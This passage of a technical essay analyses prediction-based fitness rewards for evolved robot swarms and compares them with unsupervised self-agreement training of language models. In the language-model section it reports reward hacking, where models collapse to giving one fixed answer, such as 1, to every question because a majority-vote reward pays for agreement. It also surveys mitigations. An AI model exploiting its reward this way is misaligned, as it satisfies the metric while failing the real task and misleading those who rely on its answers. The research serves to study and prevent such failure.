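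Their training results cover only about 20 steps, so they do not explain a collapse that takes hundreds. They do suggest that the later stage differs because, if a model begins to answer 1 to many unrelated questions, its errors share a direction and no longer cancel out.

For a single question, the majority vote reinforces whatever answer is already most common. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive a formula for this. If the majority answer has probability p, the best response to the current reward raises it to

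p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

Here k is greater than 1 and depends on how strongly the training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. The formula multiplies the odds of the majority answer by k. If k is 2 and p starts at 40 per cent, p rises to 57, 73, 84 and 91 per cent in four rounds. An actual training step produces only part of this increase. He and colleagues prove that p approaches 1 if the same answer keeps its majority, and *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches a similar result. Both results hold whether or not the answer is correct.

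The formula predicts that a model will settle on its most frequent answer to each question, but not that it will give the same answer to every question. Shafayat and colleagues attribute the single shared answer to the supply of new questions. With thousands of questions, the model can raise its reward more easily by learning one answer for all of them than by learning a consistent answer to each. With few questions, it can learn a consistent answer to each. Its responses to any one question then agree and earn the same reward, so training has nothing left to reinforce.

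### When models collapsed and what delayed it

The number of training questions made a large difference. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the same model on a test of only 30 questions, its accuracy did not collapse. They also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on question sets of different sizes. It remained stable with 32 or 128 questions and began to exploit the reward with 512 or more. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 questions from three random starts and got the same result.

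A stable run could still produce wrong answers. In another run, He and colleagues chose 32 questions on which the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, none of its majority answers to these questions were correct, yet the model had improved on two other sets of problems.

The timing also depended on the model. He and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 steps and Qwen2.5-1.5B within about 200, while a further-trained version of the Qwen model stayed stable throughout the run. Models that lasted longer under this reward also tended to gain more from training on correct answers. Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings they found. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), every model except one specialised in mathematics failed under prolonged training on rewards of this kind. Better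 initial knowledge therefore delays the collapse, but there is no sign that it removes the cause. These models were all fairly small, and the leading models of 2026 might last longer.

Only Shafayat and colleagues document a model that gave the same answer to every question. They identify collapse by measuring how often the reward matches what correct answers would have earned. That rate falls whether the model gives one answer to everything or settles on a different wrong answer for each question. The evidence that self-agreement training often fails is therefore stronger than the evidence that it usually ends in a single answer.

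Researchers have found several ways to delay or prevent the failure:

| Measure | Result | Would one answer to everything still earn full reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training at the peak, using a few questions with known answers | Keeps most of the gain | Yes, but training ends first |
| Train on the easiest third of the questions | No collapse in three passes through the data | Yes |
| Take the votes from a rephrased version of each question | More stable training | Yes |
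| Take the votes from a slowly updated copy of the model | More stable training | Yes, once the copy gives that answer too |
| Take the votes from the original model and never update them | More stable training | No |

The first, second and last measures come from Shafayat and colleagues. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested the other two in *Co-rewarding*. The last column is an inference from how each reward works.

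Easy questions help because the model already answers most of them consistently, which leaves little reward to gain. Rephrasing helps because an answer has to be common for both versions of a question. But a model that answers 1 to both still earns full reward, so these measures make the fixed answer harder to reach without reducing its reward.

If the votes never change, a model that answers 1 to everything earns a reward only on questions where the original model's most common answer was also 1. Fixed votes act like the built-in expectations in the reply to the dark-room objection, since the learner cannot adjust them to suit its own behaviour. They also carry information about the task, because the original model was often right. Shafayat and colleagues found that training with fixed votes was more stable than training with updated votes and performed about as well. Wilson and colleagues,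 using a different model, found that fixed votes gave much less of the benefit that correct answers give, so the more stable method may also improve the model less.

An outside check can correct the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a popular wrong answer can gain votes from round to round, and that testing the answers with a tool corrects this. According to *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the underlying limit is that the vote is a reliable reward only while the correct answer has the majority.

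### What evolution adds

The comparison by Shafayat and colleagues is the best evidence that the reward is at fault. They kept the model, the questions and the training algorithm the same, and whether the model collapsed depended on the reward. Similarly, robot networks of the same design learned to decide correctly when Kaiser rewarded correct opinions. The language model could settle on a fixed answer even though it was trained with reinforcement learning instead of evolution. Rewarding correctness prevented this in both the language model and the robots.

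The language model had no predictor, and its reward compared several of the model's answers with each other, whereas the robots' reward compared each robot's forecasts with its sensor readings. The parallel between the two rewards covers the part of the robots' score that came from their neighbours' opinions.

Evolution probably affected how the robots reached the fixed opinion. Most of the first controllers seem to have had one already, whereas the language model started with considerable skill in mathematics and had to lose it. But this difference comes mainly from the starting networks, and reinforcement learning would begin in much the same situation if it started with the same random controllers.

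Because evolution scores whole trials, it also rewards a controller for making later readings easier to predict, much as selection did in the prediction problem of Krueger and colleagues. Training only the predictor by gradient descent would not have this effect, because it would improve the forecasts without changing what the robot does. Reinforcement learning can also give a controller this incentive, because it can take later rewards into account, as SMiRL does. Any method that trains the controller on prediction accuracy has to reward it for its effect on the readings.

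A direct test would keep the colour task and fitness function and replace only the evolutionary algorithm. If the reward is the main cause, the swarm should again settle on one colour. Starting with controllers that already decide correctly would also show whether the reward can undo a working solution, as it did in the language model.

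## Adding the task to the reward

If the reward is the main cause of the fixed opinion, the obvious fix is to reward the correct opinion. Kaiser and colleagues tested two ways of doing this in the same 2023 study. One fitness function counted correct opinions and left out prediction. The other still rewarded prediction but reduced the reward when robots ended a trial with the wrong opinion. They kept the same robots, arena and six trials per genome, but ran each evolution for 600 generations instead of 300.

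### The two formulas

The task-specific fitness is the share of robots that hold the correct opinion at the last moment of a trial:

F_TS = (number of robots with the correct opinion at the end) / N

With 20 robots, each correct one adds 0.05. The formula has no term for how the robots decide or how quickly, but a trial ends after 200 seconds, which may be too soon for every robot to switch under a slow rule.

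F_TS gives partial credit because it counts the robots that choose the right colour. A controller that only repeats the robot's last opinion leaves the swarm split ten to ten and scores 0.5 on every floor. A controller that gets a few more robots to choose the right colour scores higher, so selection can favour it long before any swarm reaches consensus.

The hybrid fitness multiplies the prediction score by a penalty term:

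F_HB = ((1 − F_TS)/κ + F_TS) × F_MS

F_MS is the prediction-only fitness, and κ (kappa) is a penalty factor greater than 1. Kaiser's thesis uses the same formula under the name "penalized fitness". The term in brackets is 1 if every robot is right, which leaves the prediction score unchanged, and 1/κ if every robot is wrong. Kaiser and colleagues set κ to 2, so a wrong consensus halves the score, and a swarm with ten robots right and ten wrong keeps three quarters of its score.

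### What the penalty does to a fixed opinion

The swarms with a fixed opinion scored 0.81 for prediction. Suppose such a swarm gets that score on every floor. Under the hybrid fitness, it keeps 0.81 on the three floors where its colour is more common and drops to 0.405 on the other three. Its fitness is the lowest of the six scores, about 0.41. Using the average instead would give about 0.61.

The best genomes evolved with the hybrid fitness on the same difficulty had a median score of 0.77. The fixed opinion therefore scores lower under either scoring method, but by different margins. With parents chosen in proportion to fitness, a genome scoring 0.77 is 1.9 times as likely to be copied as one scoring 0.41, but only 1.3 times as likely as one scoring 0.61.

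A much weaker penalty would fail. If κ were 1.02, a fixed opinion would earn 0.81/1.02, or 0.79, on its worst floor, which is still more than 0.77. On these figures, κ has to exceed about 1.05 when the lowest score counts and about 1.11 when the average counts. The true thresholds are probably a little lower, because the 0.77 includes runs that lost points for failing to agree. Kaiser and colleagues tested only κ = 2.

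The penalty also changes how useless controllers rank. A swarm that stays split ten to ten predicts its neighbours less well, at perhaps 0.75 overall, but it keeps three quarters of that score after the penalty, or 0.56. It now scores higher than a swarm that always decides for white.

### Floors in mirrored pairs

Both fitness functions work only if the fixed opinion is sometimes wrong, which the swapped floor patterns ensure. The table shows the fitness that a swarm that always chooses white would have with and without the swapped patterns, again assuming 0.81 for prediction.

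| Test floors | Score that counts | F_TS | F_HB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly white only | Lowest or average | 1 | 0.81 |
| Half mostly white, half mostly black | Average | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| Half mostly white, half mostly black | Lowest | 0 | 0.41 |

If every floor were mostly white, "always white" would win even under the hybrid fitness, 0.81 to 0.77. A larger κ would not help because the penalty would never apply.

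Taking the lowest score makes the swapped floors count fully, however few of them there are. If one floor in a hundred were mostly black, "always white" would average 0.99 under F_TS, but its lowest score would be 0. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for reinforcement learning. In one example, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. Training that approximately maximises the average reward can produce a mouse that runs to the corner and ignores the cheese, provided that mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare enough. Training to minimise the largest regret in any maze, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable score, rules this out. The best achievable score should be about the same on a floor and its inverse, so the one with the lower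 score also has the larger regret.

Averaging the reward over trials can still work when robots are rewarded for the task itself. In *On the evolution of mechanisms for collective decision making in a swarm*, Almansoori, Alkilabi and colleagues (2021) evolved networks for the same task on floors split 52 to 48 between black and white. They rewarded correct opinions during the second half of each trial and averaged the reward over two mostly black and two mostly white trials. A fixed opinion would have earned half the maximum reward, but evolution found swarms that scored close to the maximum.

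The robots in their best swarm did start every trial in favour of black, though. They were therefore correct from the beginning on mostly black floors and had to switch to white on mostly white ones. This was a default that the robots abandoned when the evidence went against it, and the fitness function did not penalise it because the first half of the trial was not scored. When the researchers evolved robots that could not communicate, the best swarm also favoured black, and only 12 or 13 of its 20 robots ended up with the correct opinion on mostly white floors.

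### What evolved

The task-specific and hybrid fitness functions both produced swarms that decide. At a problem difficulty of 0.52, the median exit probability of the ten best genomes was 100 per cent with both, compared with 50 per cent for prediction alone. The median time to consensus was 90.7 seconds with the task-specific fitness and 83.7 seconds with the hybrid.

The medians do not show some of the failures. With the task-specific fitness, seven of the ten genomes led the swarm to the correct consensus in all six trials, and so did seven of the ten hybrid genomes. Of the other three hybrid genomes, two never reached consensus and one reached it in two of six trials. The hybrid genomes therefore succeeded in 44 of 60 trials, or 73 per cent, which is the exit probability that Kaiser's thesis gives for these runs. The thesis pools all the trials, while the paper takes the median genome.

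The hybrid swarms that failed to agree still leaned towards the right colour. Kaiser and colleagues write that the hybrid fitness "rigorously punishes" networks that miss the correct consensus, but a swarm with 18 of 20 robots right keeps 95 per cent of its prediction score. The researchers expect longer trials and more generations to produce a working rule in every run.

On the easier floors (difficulty 0.25), all ten genomes succeeded under both fitness functions. The median time was 54.1 seconds for the task-specific fitness and 56.7 seconds for the hybrid.

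The thesis also plots one successful hybrid genome in the same way as the fixed-opinion genome. The controller's average output and the share of neighbours in favour of white were both high on a mostly white floor and low on a mostly black one, so the neighbours' opinions had become informative about the floor.

### Against the hand-written rules

Kaiser and colleagues then compared the evolved rules with the voter model, in which a robot copies a random neighbour, and the majority rule, in which it adopts the most common opinion around it. They ran each rule 1,000 times at each of four difficulties, for up to 400 seconds per run. The table gives the results for difficulty 0.52 and for the highest difficulty, 0.82, where one colour covers 55 per cent of the tiles. The figures for evolved rules are medians over ten genomes, and black was the more common colour throughout.

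| Update rule | Time at 0.52 | Correct at 0.52 | Time at 0.82 | Correct at 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter model | 154.7 s | 97.1% | 206.3 s | 60.2% |
| Majority rule | 84.5 s | 83.5% | 94.1 s | 61.1% |
| Task-specific, evolved at 0.25 | 85.1 s | 99.6% | 140.1 s | 85.8% |
| Task-specific, evolved at 0.52 | 90.7 s | 99.7% | 151.1 s | 80.7% |
| Hybrid, evolved at 0.25 | 107.6 s | 99.4% | 152.0 s | 62.3% |
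| Hybrid, evolved at 0.52 | 93.1 s | 99.7% | 166.3 s | 70.6% |

At 0.52, the typical evolved rule is more accurate than the voter model and, in most cases, nearly as fast as the majority rule. This is an improvement because engineers usually have to trade speed against accuracy here.

On the hardest floors the two hand-written rules are about equally accurate but fail differently. Under the majority rule the robots always agree, but in 39 per cent of runs they agree on the wrong answer. Under the voter model they agree on the wrong answer in only about 13 per cent of runs, but fail to agree within 400 seconds in another 27 per cent. With more time the voter model would probably become more accurate than the majority rule, as Kaiser and colleagues expect.

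Some of the evolved controllers' advantage may come from an extra input, because they receive the floor sensor's reading while the two standard rules use only opinions. Stronger hand-written rules also exist, such as cross-inhibition, which the 2023 benchmark did not include. *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2025) compared this rule, which is modelled on house-hunting honeybees, with voter-style copying. Under cross-inhibition, a robot that hears a conflicting opinion becomes undecided, and only undecided robots adopt a neighbour's opinion. Copying worked reliably until some of the information stopped reflecting the other robots' opinions, for example because a few stubborn robots never changed theirs. Swarms of copiers then often got stuck, while cross-inhibition remained faster and more robust across a wide range of such conditions.

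### Whether prediction helped

Kaiser expected the reward for prediction to speed up decisions, but the thesis could not test this because it had no runs with the task reward alone. The 2023 study added those runs and found no speedup.

The hybrid swarms' seven-second lead during evolution disappeared in the benchmark. Among rules evolved at 0.52, the hybrid ones were 2 seconds slower than the task-specific ones on floors of that difficulty. On the hardest floors they were 15 seconds slower and less accurate, at 70.6 against 80.7 per cent. Kaiser and colleagues conclude that the prediction task seems to complicate matters, and that the hybrid fitness gave competitive rules but not better ones.

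The prediction reward probably favoured faster consensus only weakly. If forecasts of neighbours' opinions are 70 per cent accurate before consensus, as guessed earlier, agreeing ten seconds sooner raises the prediction score by only 0.005. Luck with the floor colour raises or lowers the score by about twice as much from one trial to the next. The task-specific fitness already discourages slow rules through the 200-second limit.

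The researchers still see a case for prediction in harder settings, because the hybrid rules improved when they evolved on harder floors. Hybrid rules evolved at 0.52 were at least as accurate as those evolved at 0.25 on every benchmark floor, and faster on all but the hardest. With the task-specific fitness, rules evolved on easy floors did best overall. The inference is weak because it rests on comparing hybrid rules with each other. Hybrid rules had no clear advantage at any difficulty over task-specific rules evolved on the same floors.

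In the thesis, Kaiser had reported a more encouraging result from a single hybrid genome, the one from the 0.52 runs with fitness closest to the median. It was correct in 87.6 per cent of runs on the hardest floors, but the median over all ten genomes was 17 percentage points lower. Kaiser and colleagues planned to try the hybrid fitness with other floor patterns, more than two colours, and evolution designing the whole decision process instead of only its last step. Any of these could make prediction more useful, but the 2023 results give little reason to expect it.

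### Colour bias on harder floors

Testing both colours during evolution removed the fixed opinion at the difficulty used there, but not every preference for a colour. In 2024, Kaiser tested ten controllers evolved with the task-specific fitness at a difficulty of 0.25, using 1,000 mostly black and 1,000 mostly white floors at each difficulty. At 0.25 they were always right on both. The table shows the results at 0.82 for these controllers and for two new rules that Kaiser wrote by hand.

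| Update rule | Correct on mostly black floors | Correct on mostly white floors |
|---|---|---|
| Voter model | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| Majority rule | 61.1% | 61.1% |
| Evolved (median of ten) | 85.8% | 59.2% |
| Weighted sum (HC1) | 69.5% | 80.9% |
| Conditional rule (HC2) | 77.4% | 75.0% |

The evolved controllers' results on black floors match those of the 2023 benchmark to the decimal, so these are almost certainly the same ten genomes. On mostly white floors they did no better than the voter model, so their high score of 85.8 per cent depended heavily on the choice of colour.

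Kaiser attributes this to some weights favouring one colour, a preference that matters only when the evidence is nearly balanced. On an easy floor, input from the neighbours and the floor sensor outweighs it. The fitness function did not discourage this bias, which never caused a failed trial at 0.25.

Kaiser suggests evolving on several difficulties at once. If the reward were the lowest score, that score would nearly always come from the hardest floor, and a genome's performance on the others would hardly count. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that worst-case training on the raw score can go wrong when some situations allow only a low score. Measuring the shortfall from the best achievable score avoids this, but it requires an estimate of that score for each floor.

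### From evolved networks to readable rules

Kaiser based the two hand-written rules on the inputs that had mattered most in the evolved networks. The most important input was usually the neighbours' opinions, and the floor sensor often came second.

HC1 is a weighted sum. If w is the share of neighbours in favour of white and g is the floor reading (1 for white), the robot chooses white when

0.75w + 0.25g ≥ 0.5

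HC2 uses simple conditions. The robot follows its neighbours if at least three quarters of them agree. Otherwise, the tile under it determines its opinion. A robot that has heard from no neighbours keeps its current opinion.

At a difficulty of 0.52, HC2 took about 73 seconds and was right in at least 99 per cent of runs on either colour, so it was faster than the majority rule and more accurate than the voter model. On the hardest floors, it was more accurate than both but slower than the majority rule.

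HC1 has a small, accidental bias towards white when a robot has heard three opinions. If two of them are white, the sum is at least 0.5 whatever the floor reading, so the robot chooses white. If two are black, the floor reading decides. With four stored opinions, the usual number, the rule treats the colours alike, but HC1 was still 11 points more accurate on mostly white floors than on mostly black ones at 0.82. Checking a few cases is enough to find the cause in HC1, but finding it in a network of evolved weights is much harder.

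### What the designer has to know

Both repairs require knowing the correct answer for every test floor. In simulation the experimenter knows it from laying the tiles, and the finished rule can then work on floors nobody has counted. But robots that evolve while in use could not calculate F_TS because, unlike the prediction reward, it requires someone to know the more common colour already and to collect every robot's opinion at the end of the trial.

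The formula also can no longer be reused unchanged across tasks, and that reuse was a main attraction of rewarding prediction. Hamann and Divband Soorati (2015), in *The Effect of Fitness Function Design on Performance in Evolutionary Robotics*, note that building prior knowledge into a fitness function can make evolution easier but makes studies harder to compare. In the colour task, for example, Almansoori and colleagues rewarded opinions over the second half of a trial, while Kaiser and colleagues rewarded them only at its end. Still, F_TS requires fairly little knowledge, because the designer has to know which answer is right but not how a swarm should find it.

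Perhaps the designer could supply fewer answers. Researchers have tried this with language models to prevent the collapse that can result from rewarding a model for agreeing with itself. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports another such collapse, in which a model answered 0 to science questions even when its working had reached the right result. In *TraPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for matching known answers on some questions and for agreeing with itself on the rest. Trained on 1,000 questions with answers and 3,000 without, the model averaged 42.6 per cent on six sets of mathematics problems, against 38.3 per cent for the best method that used 45,000 questions and no answers.

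Mixing the two rewards, by adding 3,000 unanswered questions with a reward for confident output to the 1,000 answered ones, raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. Yang and colleagues did better by keeping only the unanswered questions on which agreement among the model's own answers rose over training in much the same way as its accuracy on the answered questions. *GeoMin* (2026) selects questions by different signals and likewise reports outperforming fully supervised training with a tenth of the answers.

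It might be enough for the designer to know the more common colour on only two of the six floors, one mostly white and one mostly black. The designer would apply the penalty on those two and reward prediction alone on the other four. A swarm with a fixed opinion would be wrong on one of the two, so its lowest score would still be 0.41, while a swarm that decided correctly would still score 0.77. The fixed opinion would score 0.74, almost as much as the correct swarm, if the average counted instead of the lowest score. Nobody seems to have tried this on the colour task.

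## Changing what robots sense, predict and encounter

Rewarding correct opinions only works if someone knows the right answer for at least some of the floors. A designer can also keep the prediction formula and change the forecasts, the sensors or the robots' surroundings. Kaiser and Hamann have tried this with robots that move about and build patterns. No one is known to have tried it on the colour task, but the effects there can be estimated.

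### Forecasts that evolution cannot change

Evolution normally adapts the predictions to whatever the robots do. But in the reply to the dark-room objection, an animal leaves a dark room because the room violates its expectations. Kaiser gives robots such expectations by fixing some of the predictor's outputs in advance. The robots then score well on those outputs only if their behaviour produces the readings the designer chose.

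*Engineered Self-Organization for Resilient Robot Self-Assembly with Minimal Surprise* describes an attempt to obtain lines in this way. The experiments used 100 agents, each with 14 binary sensors, in the grid world where free evolution had produced mostly motionless patterns. The researchers fixed the forecasts for the two cells ahead of the agent and the two behind it at 1, meaning "occupied", and let the other ten evolve. These four values are correct for an agent in a line, but also for one in a dense group with neighbours on every side. In a further test, the researchers also fixed the other ten forecasts at 0. The table gives the share of 50 runs that ended in each pattern.

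| Forecasts | Lines, 15×15 grid | Groups, 15×15 grid | Lines, 20×20 grid | Groups, 20×20 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All evolved | 20% | 72% | 25% | 6% |
| Four fixed | 36% | 64% | 90% | 8% |
| All 14 fixed | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With four forecasts fixed, the result still depended on density. Most runs on the smaller grid ended in groups, which form easily there because agents fill 44 per cent of the cells. On the larger grid, the researchers also had to raise the mutation rate from 0.1 to 0.3 before fitness levelled off, so the fixed forecasts may not explain the whole rise from 25 to 90 per cent.

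A short calculation, not in the paper, shows why scattered agents disappeared. On the 20×20 grid, an agent that turns on the spot in a random position finds about a quarter of the cells around it occupied. If it can forecast 0 everywhere, it scores 0.75, not far below the evolved median of 0.80. With four forecasts fixed at 1, it scores

(4 × 0.25 + 10 × 0.75) / 14 = 0.61

Median evolved fitness was 0.78 with four forecasts fixed and 0.88 with all 14 fixed. Staying put had lowered fitness by 0.05 and now lowered it by 0.17 or 0.27. Moving away from all neighbours would not help much either, because an isolated agent gets the four fixed forecasts wrong and can score at most 10/14, or 0.71.

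### A task reward written in sensor values

When all 14 forecasts are fixed, the predictor has nothing left to do, and the researchers removed it. The sensor readings s are 0 or 1, so 1 − |1 − s| is simply s, and 1 − |0 − s| is 1 − s. The fitness function becomes

F = (1 / 14TN) Σₜ Σₙ [ Σ s (four line cells) + Σ (1 − s) (ten other cells) ]

This formula counts how many of the cells around each agent match the designer's pattern for a line, and it contains no forecasts. Kaiser and Hamann acknowledge that in this way "we indirectly specify a task-specific reward". The method works because it rewards the task, which the designer describes as a pattern of readings instead of in a separate formula.

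Fixing the forecasts can work better than an ordinary task reward. Kaiser evolved gathering either by fixing all 14 forecasts at 1 or by rewarding agents for being close to the centre of the swarm at the end of a run. Both methods produced only groups, but on the 20×20 grid a median of 94 per cent of agents belonged to the main structure with fixed forecasts, compared with 78 per cent with the distance reward. Fixed forecasts also don't need an overhead observer to locate the centre, because each agent can calculate its share of the score from its own sensors.

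But a designer can specify only what a single agent can sense. On the larger grid, the fixed forecasts led mostly to several clusters, while the distance reward led mostly to one. Agents deep inside small and large clusters have the same readings, so the formula gives them the same score.

The agents also cannot sense the direction of a line, because their sensors turn with them. The researchers influenced the direction through the shape of the world. On a grid of 11×18 cells, 100 agents fit best into nine horizontal rows of 11, with one agent left over. When the researchers tested each evolved controller from 20 new sets of starting positions, 52 per cent of the controllers formed mostly horizontal lines in more than half of the tests, and none formed mostly vertical ones. On the square grids, most controllers formed lines in different directions from different starting positions.

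In the colour task, no single fixed forecast would be right for s0, the share of neighbours in favour of white. Fixing the forecast at 1 would reward choosing white on every floor. The designer could fix it at 1 on mostly white floors and 0 on mostly black ones, but would then need to know which colour is more common. This part of the score would then equal the share of neighbours with the correct opinion, which is close to the task-specific reward Kaiser and colleagues had already used.

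### Blocks to build with

In *Self-Organized Construction by Minimal Surprise*, Kaiser and Hamann (2019) applied fixed forecasts to simulated robots that could rearrange their surroundings by pushing blocks around a grid. Each robot had 12 binary sensors covering the six cells in front of it, six for robots and six for blocks. A robot driving forward could push one block at a time if the cell beyond the block was empty.

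The researchers compared free forecasts with three sets of fixed ones. In all three sets, the robots predicted no other robots in front of them. For pairs, they predicted blocks only in the two cells straight ahead. For clusters, they predicted blocks in all six cells. In the last set, they predicted no blocks.

The table shows the results for 50 robots and 50 blocks on a 20×20 grid, with 20 runs of evolution per row. The "idle score" is the average score of robots that turn on the spot among randomly placed blocks, with free forecasts set to 0. This score is not from the paper.

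| Forecasts | Idle score | Median best fitness | Blocks scattered at the end | Pairs or lines | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.88 | 0.87 | 67.5% | 32.5% | 0% |
| Fixed for pairs | 0.75 | 0.82 | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| Fixed for clusters | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Fixed for no blocks | 0.88 | 0.91 | 15% | 50% | 35% |

With free forecasts, the robots moved blocks in only seven of the 20 runs and mostly turned on the spot in the others. Their median fitness was high, at 0.87, but idle robots would have scored about the same. With forecasts fixed for pairs or clusters, the robots moved blocks in every run.

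The cluster forecasts produced by far the most clusters but had the lowest fitness. Raw scores cannot be used to compare the rewards because the idle score differs between them. A score of 0.64 was a large improvement on an idle score of 0.50, but 0.87 was no improvement on an idle score of 0.88.

In the last row, the robots predicted empty cells, yet surprisingly still gathered blocks into pairs and clusters. Packing blocks together leaves more open floor, so the robots detect fewer blocks. A free predictor could also have forecast 0 everywhere, and the robots could then have scored 0.91 by clustering the blocks in the same way. Free evolution usually did not find this better solution, perhaps because it had to find suitable weights for two networks at once. Idleness was therefore easier to find under prediction-only fitness, though it was not always the best strategy.

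Robots with fixed forecasts did not always form the pattern those forecasts described. When the forecasts were set for clustering and there were 20 robots instead of 50, no clusters formed, and 90 per cent of the runs ended in pairs. Kaiser and Hamann conclude that clustering is harder with fewer robots.

### Sensors and surroundings that resist constant forecasts

A designer who does not want to choose the forecasts can try to make constant forecasts less accurate. In the grid world, the simplest way is to choose a medium density. When the grid is half full and the agents stay in random positions, a constant forecast is right only about half the time. Agents on such a grid have the most to gain by arranging themselves, but they can still settle into an arrangement where nothing moves.

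Sensor placement also affects which behaviours evolve. Before settling on 14 sensors, the researchers tested two smaller layouts on the 20×20 grid, with 20 runs each and the same fitness function. When agents sensed the eight cells around them, 75 per cent of the runs ended in random dispersion and none in lines. When they sensed only the six cells in front, 65 per cent ended in lines, 35 per cent in pairs and none in dispersion. One plausible reason is that an agent facing a stationary neighbour has a steady view ahead, and if it has sensors only at the front, movement behind or beside it cannot make its predictions wrong.

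With a lamp over the centre of the arena, a circling Thymio robot's light readings kept changing, so a constant forecast could not match them. But Kaiser and Hamann found that forecasts followed the changes closely only "in rare cases". Most circling robots' forecasts rose and fell at a lower level than the actual readings. Robots that reversed to the edge and stopped there avoided the problem because the light was dim and constant.

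Accurate forecasts may have been so rare because little of the score depended on light. Only two of the robots' 12 sensors in this arena measured it. If both light forecasts were wrong by 0.1 on average, fitness would fall by only 0.2/12, or about 0.017. The median best fitness was at least 0.97 even with the lamp. A changing signal therefore creates little selection pressure for accurate forecasts if most of the other sensors are easy to predict, or if the robots can stay where the signal is constant.

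### Tying opinions to the floor

In the colour task the robots cannot park, and their floor readings keep changing. Kaiser and colleagues instead attribute the fixed opinion to the fact that neither the decisions nor the sensors for neighbours' opinions depend on the floor sensor. They suggest that carefully configuring the predictor and the sensors might let real decision-making evolve under prediction-only fitness. Kaiser had earlier suggested giving the floor sensor more weight in the score.

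The hand-written broadcasting routine partly connects the messages robots receive to the floor, because robots with the correct opinion broadcast for longer. But this affects what they receive only while they disagree. Once they all hold one opinion, every message is the same on every floor.

The redesign worked out below is an illustration that nobody is known to have tested. Suppose that a robot still had to forecast s2, the colour of the floor at its next update, but could use only its neighbours' opinions to do so. In a swarm with a fixed opinion, these would be no help. The robots have to do well on both mostly white and mostly black floors, so the best the predictor could achieve on its worst floor would be 50 per cent. In a swarm that had agreed on the more common colour, the predictor could forecast that colour and be right 65.8 per cent of the time at a difficulty of 0.52. The floor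 sensor counts for a third of the score, so truthful opinions would be worth

(0.658 − 0.500) / 3 = 0.053

The actual predictor, as drawn in Kaiser's thesis, also receives the latest floor reading, and its recurrent units could in principle store earlier ones. The more readings it stores, the better it can identify the more common colour by itself, and the less it gains from truthful neighbours.

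| What the predictor knows about the floor | Accuracy for s2 | Fitness that truthful opinions could still add |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0.053 |
| The latest reading | 55% | 0.036 |
| The majority colour of the last five readings | 59% | 0.023 |
| The majority colour of the last nine readings | 61% | 0.017 |

A robot makes only about 11 updates in a 200-second trial, so its memory would not completely remove the incentive. Memory could remove it in a much longer trial, because a robot with enough readings has nothing to learn from its neighbours. No published result shows how many readings the evolved predictors retained.

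To restore the full incentive, the designer would have to stop feeding s2 to the predictor while still scoring its forecast of s2. The predictor also should not receive the robot's own opinion, because the controller receives s2 and could pass on the colour of the current tile by choosing it as the opinion. The recurrent units could stay, since they could store only messages from neighbours.

Truthful opinions would still have to bring enough benefit to make up for a slower decision. The next table uses the earlier guess that forecasts of s0 are 70 per cent accurate until the swarm agrees, and it counts the benefit only from then on. Its times to consensus come from the swarms that Kaiser and colleagues evolved with the task-specific reward.

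| Difficulty and trial length | Gain from better floor forecasts | Loss from deciding more slowly | Net advantage over a fixed opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52, 200 seconds | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.004 |
| 0.52, 400 seconds | 0.041 | 0.012 | 0.028 |
| 0.25, 200 seconds | 0.073 | 0.007 | 0.066 |

Under the original test conditions, the redesign would give a real decision an advantage of only 0.004, which chance differences between trials would easily hide. Longer trials and easier floors would help. At a difficulty of 0.25, one colour covers 80 per cent of the tiles, so knowing that colour is worth more, and swarms also find it faster. Kaiser and colleagues dropped this setting after the failure at a difficulty of 0.52, but by these estimates it was the better place to look for decision-making under prediction-only fitness.

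Giving the floor sensor more weight, as Kaiser suggested, would also help. If s2 counted four times as much as each of the other two sensors, the net advantage in the first row would rise from 0.004 to 0.045. If the predictor kept its floor input, the advantage would be 0.027 with a memory of one reading but only 0.006 with a memory of nine.

Even then, the reward would favour informative opinions, which need not be true. A swarm that always agreed on the rarer colour would be just as useful to the predictor as one that always agreed on the more common colour, because the predictor could evolve to treat "black" as a sign of a mostly white floor. The broadcasting routine makes this less likely because it favours the correct opinion. An experimenter could also easily spot the reversal from an exit probability near zero and correct it by swapping the labels.

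### Removing the opinion sensor

It may seem simpler to remove s0 altogether, since the fixed opinion scores well by making s0 predictable. The score would then be

F = (A₁ + A₂) / 2

The robots' opinions have little or no effect on either of the remaining sensors. With a predictor that repeats the latest floor reading, a swarm would score about (1 + 0.55)/2, or 0.775, whether its robots always choose white, choose at random or choose the colour of the tile beneath them. The controller could still help slightly by using the robot's opinion to store an old floor reading for the predictor, but the predictor's own memory can already do that.

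The controller would therefore be under almost no selection. Its weights would drift, and a controller would spread mainly because it happened to share a genome with a good predictor. Most random controllers already give a fixed opinion, and this reward would not select against them. Removing the sensor would also stop the robots from learning their neighbours' opinions, so they could not reach a decision together.

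A better version would keep s0 as an input to both networks but stop scoring predictions of it, and would again exclude the floor and the robot's own opinion from the predictor's inputs. Early agreement would then earn no reward by itself, and a slow decision would reduce the reward only by leaving less time for the decision to help. Truthful opinions would add 0.158/2, or 0.079, to the reward after consensus, for an average of 0.043 over a 200-second trial at difficulty 0.52.

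Evolution might also reach this solution more easily. Even if robots never changed their starting opinions, they would hear the more common colour somewhat more often, because its supporters broadcast for longer. A predictor that used this difference would score higher in a divided swarm than in a unanimous one with a fixed opinion, even before any controller had evolved a way of deciding.

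## Rewarding varied input alongside prediction

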